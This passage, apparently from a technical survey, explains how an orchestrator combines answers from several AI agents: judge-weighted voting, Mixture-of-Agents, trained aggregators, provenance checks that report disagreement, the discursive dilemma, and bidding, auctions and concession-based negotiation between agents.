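Their best rules combined the judge's ranking with the vote. In one version, the top-ranked answer gets 8² = 64 points, the next gets 7² = 49, and so on down to 1, and the option with the highest total wins. Suppose two agents choose option A and the other six choose option B. B would win an ordinary vote, but if the judge ranks A's two justifications first and second, A wins with 64 + 49 = 113 points to B's 91.

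Ordinary voting was right 63.82% of the time. Taking the judge's top choice raised this to 69.04%, and combining votes with ranks gave 70.82% to 70.95%, depending on how steeply the points fell with rank. All the methods used the same candidates, so the gain of about seven percentage points over ordinary voting is entirely due to selection. An ordinary system may gain less. To get varied answers, Ji and colleagues told the model to consider a different option in each attempt, and one attempt chosen at random was right only 42.53% of the time.

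The judge was most useful when correct answers were present but outnumbered. When between an eighth and five eighths of the attempts at a question were correct, the judge's top choice beat the vote by 7.87 points. When more than five eighths, but not all, were correct, the vote beat the judge by 3.22 points.

The judge's advantage also depended on the number of candidates. It was 13.52 points with two candidates, but there was no clear difference with 14 or 16. An orchestrator that consults three or four chatbots is near the end of this range that favours the judge.

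### When can an orchestrator trust a judge?

Ji and colleagues measured the judge's reliability as the probability that it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. When correct answers were rarest, this probability fell below the 50% expected from guessing, so the judge preferred the wrong answer more often than not. Its reliability rose steeply as correct answers became more common, and was halfway to its maximum when about 15% of the answers were correct.

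Ji and colleagues repeated the test with pools that always contained two correct and six incorrect candidates and found nearly the same curve, so the judge was not simply counting answers. When a model rarely gets a question right, its wrong answers also seem to be hard to tell from right ones. The curve was different on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where the halfway point was 29% for multiple-choice questions and 37% for open ones.

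The judge's performance changed with the model that wrote the candidate answers, so a judge's score on a public benchmark may be a poor predictor of how it will perform with a particular group of chatbots. A developer would need to test it on those chatbots' own replies.

Judges can also favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. Ji and colleagues list its position in the prompt, its length, and whether the judge's own model wrote it. The effect of position can be large in weaker models. In Ai and colleagues' tests on a two-option health task, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose option A 76% of the time and a small Qwen model chose it 21% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it almost exactly half the time.

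In *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) found a way to use one of these biases. They gave 220 competition mathematics problems to groups of three models, each of which wrote three solutions. On average, the nine solutions included a correct answer for 83.6% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 72.2%.

If all three models mainly give the same answer, the method returns it. Otherwise, it keeps one solution for each distinct answer, up to four, which hides how many solutions supported each answer. A model then rewrites the solutions in the same plain prose, which removes much of the difference in style. The three models judge the rewritten solutions, and if they agree, the method returns their choice.

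If the judges disagree, each one chooses again under pressure. Its preferred answer appears once and the strongest competing answer appears twice, with a different solution each time. If the competing answer has only one solution, the method reverses the order of the candidates instead. The judges abandoned 59.8% of their wrong choices but only 19.1% of their right ones.

Simply asking the judges again changed 44.2% of wrong choices and 11.7% of right ones, a smaller gap. When the competitor was repeated word for word, the judges still changed 56.2% of wrong choices and 18.9% of right ones. Repetition without any new argument therefore accounts for most of the effect.

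The final decision uses both rounds:

1. Return an answer if at least one judge chose it both times and more than half of the judges chose it the second time.
2. If no answer qualifies, return the one that more than half of the judges chose the first time.
3. If there is no such answer either, return the one with the most votes over both rounds.

For example, suppose the judges first choose 12, 15 and 18. Under pressure, the first judge keeps 12, the second switches from 15 to 12, and the third keeps 18. The method returns 12, because one judge chose it twice and two of the three chose it in the second round. The solutions that originally supported 12 don't count as votes.

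This method was 3.2 to 6.2 points more accurate than the best competing method, depending on the models used. It recovered 53.6% of the correct answers that were in the pool but that voting had missed, and kept 98.4% of the correct answers that voting had chosen.

Even the choices that the judges kept under pressure were wrong more than half the time. In the cases that reached the second round, the judges' first choices were right 30.3% of the time, and the ones they kept were right 46.9% of the time. An orchestrator could reasonably treat such a case as unresolved and tell the user that its sources disagree.

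Lee and colleagues tested only four fairly small open models, and only on mathematics, where it is easy to tell whether two answers match. The method used between 167,000 and 239,000 tokens per problem, much more than most customer questions would justify. Rewriting is riskier outside mathematics, because a small change to the wording of an insurance condition could alter its meaning.

Black-box chatbots may not show their reasoning, which would leave a judge with only their conclusions. Ji and colleagues tested the effect of this on 713 difficult pools. The judge ranked a correct candidate above an incorrect one 68.4% of the time when it saw answers and justifications, and 65.4% of the time when it saw answers alone. When they attached justifications to the wrong answers, the figure fell to 48.2%, slightly worse than guessing.

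## Writing one answer from several

Each bot's reply answers only part of the traveller's question, so the orchestrator has to combine the two. It can paste them together, have a language model write a new answer from them, or use a method in between.

### Four ways to combine replies

The simplest method is to join the replies end to end, as Zolitschka's composing agent did. The traveller would read "Your connection is 50 minutes. Your policy covers missed connections if the airline scheduled at least 90 minutes." This keeps every reply intact, but she has to compare the numbers herself. If she had asked three bots for hotels near the airport, she would read some names three times.

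For lists, the orchestrator can take the union of the items, which keeps everything that any agent named but removes duplicates. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners*, used this method in a biomedical question-answering contest. Their program combined lists from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and a team of agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

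1. It pools all the items, along with the synonyms that each model gave for them.
2. It groups items that share a synonym.
3. It puts the groups that all three sources named first, then those that two named, then the rest.
4. It merges the synonyms in each group and picks one as the main name.
5. It keeps at most 12 groups.

No language model writes anything at this stage, so the program can't invent an item. It can keep a wrong one, though.

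With a template, a developer writes the answer in advance and leaves gaps: "Your connection is __ minutes. Your policy requires __ minutes, so it would/would not pay." The orchestrator extracts the two numbers from the replies, and a line of code compares them. The insurance condition always keeps its approved wording. But a template works only for questions the developer foresaw. If the insurer's bot added that the policy makes an exception when the airline has moved the first flight, the template would have no gap for it.

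The orchestrator usually puts its instructions and all the replies into one long prompt, and a language model writes a new answer from it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows*, point out that this wastes computation, because the merging model reprocesses text that the agents' models already processed while writing it. They trained a merging model to use the agents' internal states directly. It matched or beat ordinary merging on seven of nine datasets and began its answer 2.5 to 11 times sooner. However, all the agents must run on the same underlying model and expose those states, which rules out other companies' black-box chatbots.

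### When can a merged answer beat every candidate?

In an example from Galat and Rizoiu, the correct list is {A, C}, one agent answers {A, B} and another answers {B, C}. Each agent has found only one of the two correct items, so an orchestrator that returns either list unchanged will miss the other. The union {A, B, C} contains both correct items.

They describe the wrong item B as the downside of this gain, but in this example both agents had already named B, so the share of listed items that are correct rises from one half to two thirds. The downside appears when only one agent makes a mistake. If the first agent had answered {A, C} and the second {A, B}, the union would add B to the first agent's fully correct list.

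The oracle ceiling also applies when answers can earn partial credit. On each question, a selector can't score higher than the best candidate, so its average can't exceed the average of those best scores. A better judge can bring a selector closer to this limit but not past it. Fusion isn't bound by this limit, because its answer need not be one of the candidates, but it can also score far below it.

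In practice, on 83 list questions, the union found only slightly more of the correct items than GPT-5.5, the best single source (65.3% compared with 64.4%). A smaller share of the items it listed were correct (65.3% compared with 70.7%), and it also scored lower on F1, which combines the two measures. Galat and Rizoiu didn't calculate the oracle ceiling for these lists, so it is unclear whether the union passed it.

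Fusion can't improve on a candidate that is already short, complete and correct. If the traveller only asks when her second flight leaves and the airline's bot gives the right time, a merged answer can at best repeat it, and it might change the time or add a doubt from a bot that has no access to the booking. Fusion is also unnecessary for a yes-or-no question once one agent has said yes and another no, because the orchestrator only has to choose between them.

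### LLM-Blender and Mixture-of-Agents

Early fusion systems for language models merged several attempts at the same request, not parts of an answer from different specialists. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, sent each request to 11 open models. None of them dominated. Vicuna, the most frequent winner, gave the best answer to only 21% of the requests. LLM-Blender therefore ranks the answers to each request before it fuses them:

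1. A small ranking model reads the request together with two answers and estimates how much better one is than the other. It does this for every pair in both orders, because the order can change the verdict. Eleven answers require 110 comparisons.
2. The system adds up each answer's margins over all the others.
3. A fusing model with three billion parameters reads the request and the three highest-scoring answers, then writes a new one.

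Jiang and colleagues trained both models on requests that came with a reference answer. The ranking model learned to rank answers higher when they were closer to the reference, and the fusing model learned to produce the reference from the candidates. ChatGPT compared the results of 12 methods on 5,000 test requests. LLM-Blender's average rank was 3.2, compared with 3.90 for the best single model.

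Mixture-of-Agents needs no training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, arranged six open models in layers:

1. In the first layer, all six models answer the request separately.
2. In the second, each of the six receives the request and all six answers, and writes a new answer.
3. In the third, a single model, the aggregator, receives the six new answers and writes the final one.

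The process takes 13 model calls. The merging prompt includes a warning that some of the answers may be biased or wrong and an instruction not to simply copy them.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares a system's responses to 805 instructions with GPT-4's own. After a correction for length, the mixture's win rate against GPT-4 was 65.1%, and GPT-4o's was 57.5%. The mixture also clearly beat a version in which the aggregator picked one of the answers instead of writing its own. Since AlpacaEval measures a language model's preferences, some of these gains may reflect the judge's biases.

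The models that wrote the best answers were not the best at merging them. The system scored 63.8% when WizardLM supplied the answers and another model merged them, but 52.9% when WizardLM merged the answers of all six models. The gap was larger for Llama 3, which scored 60.6% as a source of answers and 45.0% as the merger. Developers should therefore test how well a model merges answers, even if it is known for answering questions well.

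### Several models or one good one?

Wang and colleagues concluded that answers from different models contribute more than repeated answers from the same model. A two-layer version scored 61.3% with answers from six models and 56.7% with six answers from one model.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, got the opposite result with a method they call Self-MoA. They gave the same aggregator six answers from WizardLM, the strongest of the six models. This scored 65.7%, compared with their figure of 59.1% for the two-layer mixture. WizardLM alone scored 53.1%.

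They suspect that the earlier experiment had repeated a weaker model. The Mixture-of-Agents paper's figures support this. The score of 56.7% matches the one the paper reports for Qwen1.5-110B as the only source of answers. WizardLM scored 63.8% in that role, higher than the mixture's 61.3%.

Mixing models makes the answers more varied, but it usually lowers their average quality because some of the models are weaker. To measure this trade-off, Li and colleagues tried about 70 combinations of models and randomness settings on each of three tests and fitted the equation

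t = αq + βd + γ

where t is the accuracy of the merged answers, q is the average accuracy of the models that supplied the candidates, and d is the diversity of those candidates, measured roughly as the number of distinct answers. They put q and d on a common scale so that α and β are comparable. Both mattered on every test, but quality mattered more. On mathematics, raising quality by one standard deviation added 4.7 points and raising diversity by one standard deviation added 2.8. On code, the figures were 4.5 and 1.4.

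The three tests used a general model, a coding model and a mathematics model, so they are especially relevant to an orchestrator with specialists. The table compares the best single model on each test with mixtures of the three models.

| Method | General knowledge | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from the best model | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of 13 mixtures | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
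| Six answers from the best model, merged by the general model | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| Six answers from the best model, merged by that model | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% (three answers) |

On code and mathematics, every mixture did worse than a single answer from the right specialist. This was true even when the general model merged six answers that all came from the mathematics model. The mathematics model merged only three answers, because it can't process long prompts. An orchestrator that can identify the right specialist for a question should probably query only that one, perhaps several times.

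That advice depends on good routing. Li and colleagues also considered a mixed set of questions that were not labelled with the test they came from. On that set, two mixtures beat six answers from the coding model, the best model overall, by only 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points.

Mixing models of similar strength didn't clearly help either. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B were almost equally accurate on general knowledge. Merging three answers from each gave 70.7% accuracy, between the results for merging six Qwen answers (69.0%) and six Llama answers (71.3%).

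In all these experiments, every model could attempt the whole question, which neither of the traveller's bots can.

### Training a model to merge

Both versions of Mixture-of-Agents rely on a prompt to make an ordinary model merge answers well. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, AggLM, for the task. AggLM receives a mathematics problem, eight attempted solutions, and instructions to fix mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas. The prompt also includes a warning that any, all or none of the solutions may be correct.

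The training data came from about 40,000 problems with known answers. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, attempted each problem 128 times, which gave 16 sets of eight solutions per problem. Zhao and colleagues called a set hard if its most common answer was wrong and easy otherwise. They kept all the hard sets and added half as many easy ones, for a total of 446,220 examples.

AggLM started as a copy of the same small model and was trained with reinforcement learning. For each set, it wrote eight merged solutions. Each received a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 if not, and training made outputs like the correct ones more likely.

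AggLM's score depended on the mix of easy and hard sets used in training. On the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, it scored 50.0%, compared with 46.1% when trained on hard sets alone, 46.7% when trained on all the sets, and 44.9% with no training. A model trained only on hard sets rarely earns a reward, while one trained on too many easy sets learns little about picking out a correct answer that is in the minority.

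AggLM beat voting on all four contests in the test. The HMMT is a contest run by Harvard and MIT students.

| Contest | One solution | Vote of eight | Merging without training | AggLM | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.9% | 67.9% | 63.6% | 70.7% | 76.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.7% | 45.9% | 44.9% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| HMMT 2024 | 22.5% | 29.0% | 29.5% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | 22.8% | 26.7% | 27.9% | 32.1% | 44.3% |

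Without training, the small model's merged answers were no more accurate than a vote on two of the contests, and only slightly more accurate on the others. AggLM's advantage was largest when the eight solutions disagreed most. It also worked on solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-8B, that was not used in its training, raising accuracy on HMMT 2024 from 44.6% with voting to 53.0%.

In this table, AggLM always scores below the oracle ceiling. In another test, it merged solutions that the small model had written with its reasoning mode switched off, and it scored 17.0% on HMMT 2024, above the ceiling of 16.1%. This suggests that AggLM sometimes found a correct answer when all eight solutions were wrong, but the margin is small. Each contest has only 30 problems, although Zhao and colleagues reduced the noise by testing many sets of solutions per problem. The method also needs training questions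 with answers that a program can check. An airline could produce such questions about connection times, but automatically scoring a long explanation of a customer's options would be much harder.

### Searching the agents' full records

A final reply can leave out evidence that the agent found along the way. The full record of a long web search may contain a hundred queries and page visits, and eight such records won't fit into one prompt. An orchestrator could summarise each record first, but this takes extra computation and may drop important details.

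In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) instead let the merging model look things up in the agents' records. Their system, AggAgent, gives the model tools to retrieve the final answers, search a record for keywords, read a chosen part of a record in full, and submit the merged answer.

AggAgent usually starts by reading all the final answers to find where they disagree. It then searches the records for evidence for the disputed claims and reads the surrounding steps if a search result isn't enough. For example, if six agents name one person and two name another, it can check which name appeared on a web page and which was a guess.

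Lee and colleagues ran eight copies of an agent on each task in six benchmarks, four with questions that require searching and two with long research or medical answers. They repeated this with three models, and the same model did the merging each time.

| Model | One run | Merging final answers | Merging summaries | AggAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30.0 | 42.6 | 41.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 40.2 | 52.8 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
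| MiniMax-M2.5 | 44.0 | 54.9 | 53.9 | 57.3 |

AggAgent added 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs, while merging the final answers added 3.7% and merging summaries added 41%.

Merging summaries worked especially poorly for long answers. With GLM-4.7-Flash, it scored 7.4 on difficult medical questions, less than a single run (8.7). Merging the final answers scored 15.7, and AggAgent scored 28.0.

Writing a new answer was also much better than picking the best run on these long tasks, because different runs had covered different points. It made less difference on the search questions, where a run tended to be clearly right or wrong. But AggAgent sometimes got a search question right when all eight runs had got it wrong. When the stronger MiniMax model merged GLM's runs, AggAgent scored above the oracle ceiling on one search benchmark, which no selector can do.

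To find out why AggAgent fails, Lee and colleagues read MiniMax cases where at least one of the eight runs was right but the merged answer was wrong. They sorted the failures into four kinds:

- AggAgent never retrieved the decisive evidence.
- It retrieved the evidence but misread or ignored it.
- A plausible but wrong run misled it.
- It had the right pieces but didn't put them together properly.

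Of the 19 failures on Humanity's Last Exam, 13 were misreadings and each of the other kinds accounted for two. On DeepSearchQA, which asks for complete lists, misreadings made up about 58% of the failures and poor assembly about 19%. Those two percentages are less certain because the published percentages don't fit the stated total of 45 failures. The merging model mostly had the right evidence, so better search tools would fix only a small part of the problem.

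An orchestrator of black-box agents can't copy this design. AggAgent still worked well without the agents' private reasoning, losing between 0.03 and 2.8 points, but it needed their search results. A chatbot's owner could help by returning the relevant passages with the reply. The insurer's bot, for example, could quote the clause about missed connections.

### Merging claim by claim can produce a contradiction

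When agents disagree, an orchestrator can split their answers into separate claims and keep the ones most agents accept. This method can fail even if every agent reasons perfectly.

Suppose the traveller has missed her flight and filed a claim. Her policy pays only if it covers the cause of the delay (P) and she claimed in time (Q). Three agents read the same documents:

| | P: the policy covers the cause | Q: she claimed in time | P and Q: the policy pays |
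|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent with one another. But an orchestrator that takes the majority view on each question would tell her that the policy covers the cause, that she claimed in time, and that the policy won't pay. Only Agent 1 is in the majority on both of the first two questions.

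Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges, who may agree by majority that a contract existed and that the defendant's conduct would breach it, yet also vote that the defendant isn't liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it the discursive dilemma and prove that replacing the majority vote with another rule doesn't remove it. Their theorem applies to two or more people who judge at least P, Q, "P and Q" and its negation. No procedure can meet all of these conditions:

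- It accepts any combination of views, provided that each person's own views are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them.
- It gives every person the same weight.
- It decides every claim by the same rule, using only people's views on that claim.
- Its results are always complete and consistent, and include everything that follows from them.

An orchestrator has to give up one of these. The most natural choice is to treat some claims as more basic than others. The orchestrator would let the agents vote on P and Q, then work out the conclusion from those results and ignore the agents' votes on it, so the traveller would hear that the policy pays. It could instead give one agent authority, for example by following the insurer's bot on everything about the policy. It could also have the agents discuss the case until they agree, or leave the conclusion open and tell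 the traveller that they disagree.

Voting separately on P and Q misses fewer correct yeses than voting directly on the conclusion, but it produces more false ones. Suppose three agents vote by majority, and each judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, independently. If both conditions are true, voting on the conditions gives the correct yes 80% of the time, while voting on the conclusion gives it only 70% of the time. If just one condition is true, voting on the conditions gives a false yes 9.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for voting on the conclusion. An insurer and a customer might well prefer different rules because they are harmed by different mistakes.

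A language model that merges replies doesn't normally count votes, but if it settles each sentence separately, it can still produce an answer whose reasons don't support its conclusion. The orchestrator should therefore check each sentence on its own and also check the conclusion against the reasons in the finished answer.

### Tracing each sentence to a source

A merged answer can also contain a claim that no agent made. To catch this, the orchestrator can link each sentence to the replies that support it. In the answer to the traveller's original question, "Your connection is 50 minutes" comes from the airline's bot and "The policy requires at least 90 minutes" comes from the insurer's bot. "The policy will not pay" is in neither reply but follows from the two together, so it needs links to both.

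A second language model usually does the checking. It reads each sentence alongside the agents' replies and decides whether they support it. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, turn the results into a score:

support = supported sentences ÷ all sentences

A score of 1 means that every sentence has a basis in the replies, but the replies themselves may be false. If the airline's bot misreads the booking as 95 minutes, a merged answer that repeats the mistake still scores 1. The score also doesn't detect synthesis loss, because an answer that leaves out an important exception can have perfect support for everything it includes.

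### Reporting disagreement instead of merging

Most systems that trace their sentences use the links for citations or for later investigation. Masłowski and Chudziak use the score to decide whether the user gets a merged answer at all. Their provenance gate works as follows:

1. It collects the agents' discussion and the documents they used, and allows no other evidence.
2. Gemini 3 Flash writes a merged answer.
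3. Gemini 3.1 Pro checks each sentence and calculates the support score.
4. If the score is at least 0.95, the system publishes the answer.
5. Otherwise, Flash receives a list of the unsupported sentences and tries again, up to a limit of three attempts.
6. If no attempt passes, the system publishes a "Divergence Report" with fixed fields for the unresolved claims and the sources that conflict.

In an answer of fewer than 20 sentences, one unsupported sentence pushes the score below the 0.95 threshold.

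Masłowski and Chudziak tested the gate on 90 simulated meetings of a crisis committee with a fixed budget. Some meetings included shocks such as contradictory sensor readings.

| | High conflict | Low conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Average support before the gate | 0.288 | 0.183 |
| Average support after the rewrites | 0.617 | 0.586 |
| Cases with no merged answer | 75% | 60% |

The rewrites more than doubled the support, but most drafts still fell far short of the threshold. In the high-conflict cases, the drafts that failed can't have averaged much more than 0.5, given the overall average and the share that passed. Without the gate, users would have received the failed drafts as finished answers.

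This result is partly due to the set-up. To imitate decisions under time pressure, the writing prompt pressed Flash for a consensus and gave it no way to reply that there wasn't one. A writer that could describe the disagreement would probably have produced better-supported drafts. Disagreement also can't fully explain the poor support, because the low-conflict meetings started with even lower scores.

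The choice of checker made a large difference. When Flash checked answers that Flash had written, it wrongly approved unsafe compromises 85.6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same texts an average score of 0.300 and rejected 63.3% of the outputs that the evidence couldn't reconcile. However, Pro was not independently checked. It both guided the rewrites and scored the results, which Masłowski and Chudziak acknowledge is circular, and they have yet to compare its verdicts with human ones.

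In a separate study, 33 people, mostly students or graduates in technical subjects, compared ordinary merged answers with the gate's output. Two thirds found the ordinary answers more fluent. In a case where the committee was deadlocked, 75.8% found the Divergence Report more faithful to the evidence, and participants rated their trust in it at 3.27 out of 5, compared with 2.45 for the ordinary answer. In a case with less conflict, they trusted the two about equally.

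A crisis committee may prefer no recommendation to an invented one, but a customer-service assistant that failed to merge its replies 60% of the time, even in easy cases, would be hard to sell. When merging failed, the traveller would get both bots' statements and have to compare 50 with 90 herself, as if the orchestrator had just joined the replies end to end. The orchestrator could stay more useful by applying the strict check only to sentences that could cost her money, such as those about whether the policy pays, and deleting other unsupported sentences. If the agents really conflicted, for example by reading the same clause differently, it could show her both readings and tell her to ask the insurer.

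## Bidding, negotiation and debate between agents

An orchestrator can leave some decisions to the agents. They can bid for a task, bargain over who does what, promise to keep each other informed, or argue about an answer until they agree. Researchers developed most of these methods between 1980 and the late 1990s for programs that exchanged formal messages. Debate in ordinary language began with language models.

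### The Contract Net

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how computers on a network can distribute tasks without a central controller. The computer that hands out a task is its manager, and the one that carries it out is its contractor. These roles apply only to that task, so a contractor can also split its task and become the manager of the parts.

Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some computers have sensors but little processing power, and others have processing power but no sensors. A computer without sensors gets its data in four steps:

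1. **Announcement.** The manager broadcasts a short description of the task. It includes who may bid (computers in area A that have a sensor), what a bid must contain (the bidder's position and its sensors) and a deadline.
2. **Bid.** Each eligible computer ranks the announcements it has received, in this case by distance, and bids to work for the nearest manager.
3. **Award.** The manager picks a group of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors, and tells each one which sensors to use.
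4. **Report.** The contractors send back their results, either in instalments or all at once.

In bidding, both sides choose, since the manager selects sensors spread across its area and each sensor computer selects a manager close by. A router uses only its own estimate of which agent is suitable, and sends that agent the request even if it is busy. Bidding also makes it easy to add agents, because a new agent can bid as soon as it can read the announcements.

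If nobody bids, the manager can't tell why. Smith therefore lets it demand an immediate reply, which can be "busy", "ineligible" or "low ranking" (the agent prefers other tasks). If everyone is busy, the manager can announce the task again later. If everyone is ineligible, it can relax the requirements. An orchestrator could use the same replies to detect requests that no agent can handle, such as the traveller's question about a visa.

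A manager that has already identified the right agent can skip the bidding and send that agent the contract. The agent may refuse but must give a reason.

Bidding adds messages, and each chatbot's bid may require a call to a language model. Asking forty chatbots to bid on a question could take more computation than answering it. Smith recommended fairly large tasks for a similar reason, since the gain from sharing the work has to exceed the effort of arranging it.

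The protocol also assumes that the agents are on the same side, as WARREN's were. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) defines distributed problem solving as the cooperative solution of problems.

### The most confident bidder may be the wrong one

A chatbot's bid is often a confidence score, like the number between 0 and 1 that IBM's agents return with their previews. Suppose agent A bids 0.9 but is right 60% of the time, and agent B bids 0.7 but is right 75% of the time. An orchestrator that picks the highest bid will always choose A and get 60% of its answers right, when choosing B would get 75% right. A's bid may be too high because its model is overconfident, but an owner who notices how the orchestrator chooses can also raise the number deliberately to win more work.

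One remedy is to charge each agent a penalty equal to the squared difference between its claim and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. When A claims 0.9, it pays 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If it claims 0.6 instead, the average is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. In general, an agent that is right with probability p and claims c pays on average

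(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The agent's claim affects only the first part, which is zero when c = p. Any agent, good or bad, therefore gets the lowest penalty by making an honest claim.

This holds only if the claim has no other effect on the agent's income, but here it also decides who gets the job. A can beat B's 0.7 by claiming 0.71, which adds about 0.012 to A's average penalty. If the job is worth more than that to A's owner, the owner still gains from exaggerating. The orchestrator could raise the penalties, but it would then have to pay honest agents enough to cover them, because even an honest agent that is right 75% of the time pays 0.19 on average.

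It may be simpler to keep a record of each agent's results and use it to correct the agent's stated confidence. If A has been right 60% of the time when it stated 0.9, the orchestrator can treat its "0.9" as 0.6. Both remedies require somebody to check the answers. That is easy for a flight time, but it may take months to find out whether an insurance answer was right, because the insurer has to decide the claim first.

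### Buying answers at auction

Agents from different companies may also bid on price. Suppose three bots can look up later flights, and a lookup costs their owners 3, 5 and 6 cents. If the orchestrator pays the lowest bidder the amount it bid, the owner of the 3-cent bot will try to guess the next-lowest bid and stay just below it. If the guess is too high, that owner loses the job even though its bot could do it for the least money.

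In a second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction, the lowest bidder still wins but receives the second-lowest bid, which is 5 cents here. The owner with the lowest cost now has no reason to bid anything but that cost, 3 cents, whatever the others bid. A bid of 4 would earn the same 5 cents, and a bid above 5 would lose a profitable job. A bid of 2 would make a difference only if a rival bid between 2 and 3, and the owner would then have to do the job for less than it costs. The orchestrator pays 2 cents more than the winner's cost.

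The guarantee holds only if each owner can work out its own costs and the owners do not collude. If the second owner agreed to stay out, the first would receive 6 cents. The bidders also have to trust the orchestrator not to invent a bid of 3.1 cents to lower the payment. The rule makes bidders honest only about cost, so they can still misstate quality.

An orchestrator that has measured each bot's accuracy can take it into account when comparing bids. If a correct answer is worth 20 cents, a bot that bids 3 cents and is right 60% of the time offers a net value of 0.6 × 20 − 3 = 9 cents. A bot that bids 5 cents and is right 75% of the time offers 0.75 × 20 − 5 = 10 cents, so it wins. The orchestrator pays it 6 cents, the price at which its net value would equal its rival's. Each bot still does best by bidding its true cost. If the bots reported their own accuracy, however, the problem of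 exaggerated confidence would return.

An auction can also determine the wording of a merged answer. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, Duetting and colleagues consider advertisers who share a single generated text. Each advertiser bids money for influence and has a language model that represents its preferred text. For each token, the system blends the models' probabilities, giving higher bidders more weight, and draws from the result. Suppose an airline's model gives the word "rebook" a probability of 80% and an insurer's gives it 20%. If the airline bids three times as much and the system takes an average weighted by bid, the blended probability is 65%. Duetting and colleagues derive a second-price rule for such auctions, which requires that a higher bid always moves the text towards the bidder's preferences.

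This may be a fair way to divide an advertisement, but it ignores whether the text is true. The traveller needs to find out whether her policy pays, and she can't learn that from a compromise weighted by two companies' bids. The method also needs each model's probabilities for the next token, which most black-box agents don't provide.

### Bargaining by concession

Two agents with equal standing have to reach a deal that both accept, whereas in an auction one party sets the rules and picks a winner. *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) studies this with two postmen who can exchange letters before they set out. A deal divides all the letters between them. Its value to a postman is the distance he would have walked alone minus the distance he walks under the deal. If they can't agree, each delivers his own letters. This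 outcome, called the conflict deal, is worth zero to both.

They negotiate by what Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, calls a textbook method:

1. Both agents propose a deal at the same time.
2. If one agent values the other's proposal at least as highly as its own, they adopt that proposal. If this is true of both agents, they toss a coin.
3. Otherwise, each agent either offers a deal that is better for the other or repeats its last offer.
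4. If both repeat their offers, they get the conflict deal.

Because there are only finitely many deals and each concession has to improve on the last, the process always ends.

Who should concede? The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed that it should be the agent with more to lose from a breakdown. An agent's willingness to risk conflict is

risk = (value of its own offer − value of the other's offer) ÷ value of its own offer

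where both values are the agent's own. The agent with the lower risk concedes, and if the risks are equal, both do.

Suppose the airline's agent (A) and the insurer's agent (B) are negotiating over who pays for a rebooked flight and a hotel. A values its own offer at 10 and B's offer at 4, so its risk is (10 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.6. B values its own offer at 8 and A's at 6, so its risk is (8 − 6) ÷ 8 = 0.25. B concedes because accepting A's offer would mean losing only a quarter of the value it hopes to get, a smaller share than A would lose by accepting B's.

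B should concede just enough that A has to concede next. A new offer worth 7 to B and 9 to A would lower A's risk to (10 − 9) ÷ 10 = 0.1, below B's new risk of (7 − 6) ÷ 7 ≈ 0.14.

Zeuthen's rule is equivalent to multiplying each offer's value to A by its value to B and having the agent whose offer has the lower product concede. A's first offer has a product of 10 × 6 = 60 and B's has 4 × 8 = 32, so B concedes, and its second offer has 9 × 7 = 63. If both agents follow the rule, they reach the deal with the highest product. No other deal would be better for one of them without being worse for the other.

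An agent can sometimes gain by breaking the rule at the last step. Suppose two postmen each have one letter for the same address, and each proposes that the other deliver both. Their risks are equal, so both should concede, and a coin toss then decides who goes. But if one postman is sure that the other will follow the rule, he can repeat his first offer and stay at home. Zlotkin and Rosenschein fix this by having the agents choose at random, with calculated probabilities, whether to concede at the last step. Endriss points out that this gives up efficiency, since both agents may refuse to concede and end in conflict.

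Endriss also describes a much simpler method, in which each agent makes one proposal and the proposal with the higher product wins. Each agent's best strategy is to find the deals with the highest product and propose the one it likes most. The method is efficient and safe from that kind of manipulation, and for chatbots it would save many model calls. But somebody has to calculate the products, which requires knowing both agents' true values.

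### When does it pay to lie?

Zlotkin and Rosenschein first assume that each agent has complete information about the other's letters. They then drop this assumption and have the agents declare their letters before negotiating.

In one example, two postmen negotiate over who delivers which letters on a loop road 8 units long. Postman A has letters for addresses b and f, and postman B has one for e. If both are honest, they toss a coin and the loser delivers everything, so each saves 4 units on average. If A hides the letter for b, he seems to have less work, and the only acceptable deal is for B to deliver to both e and f. A then walks 2 units to deliver the hidden letter and saves 6.

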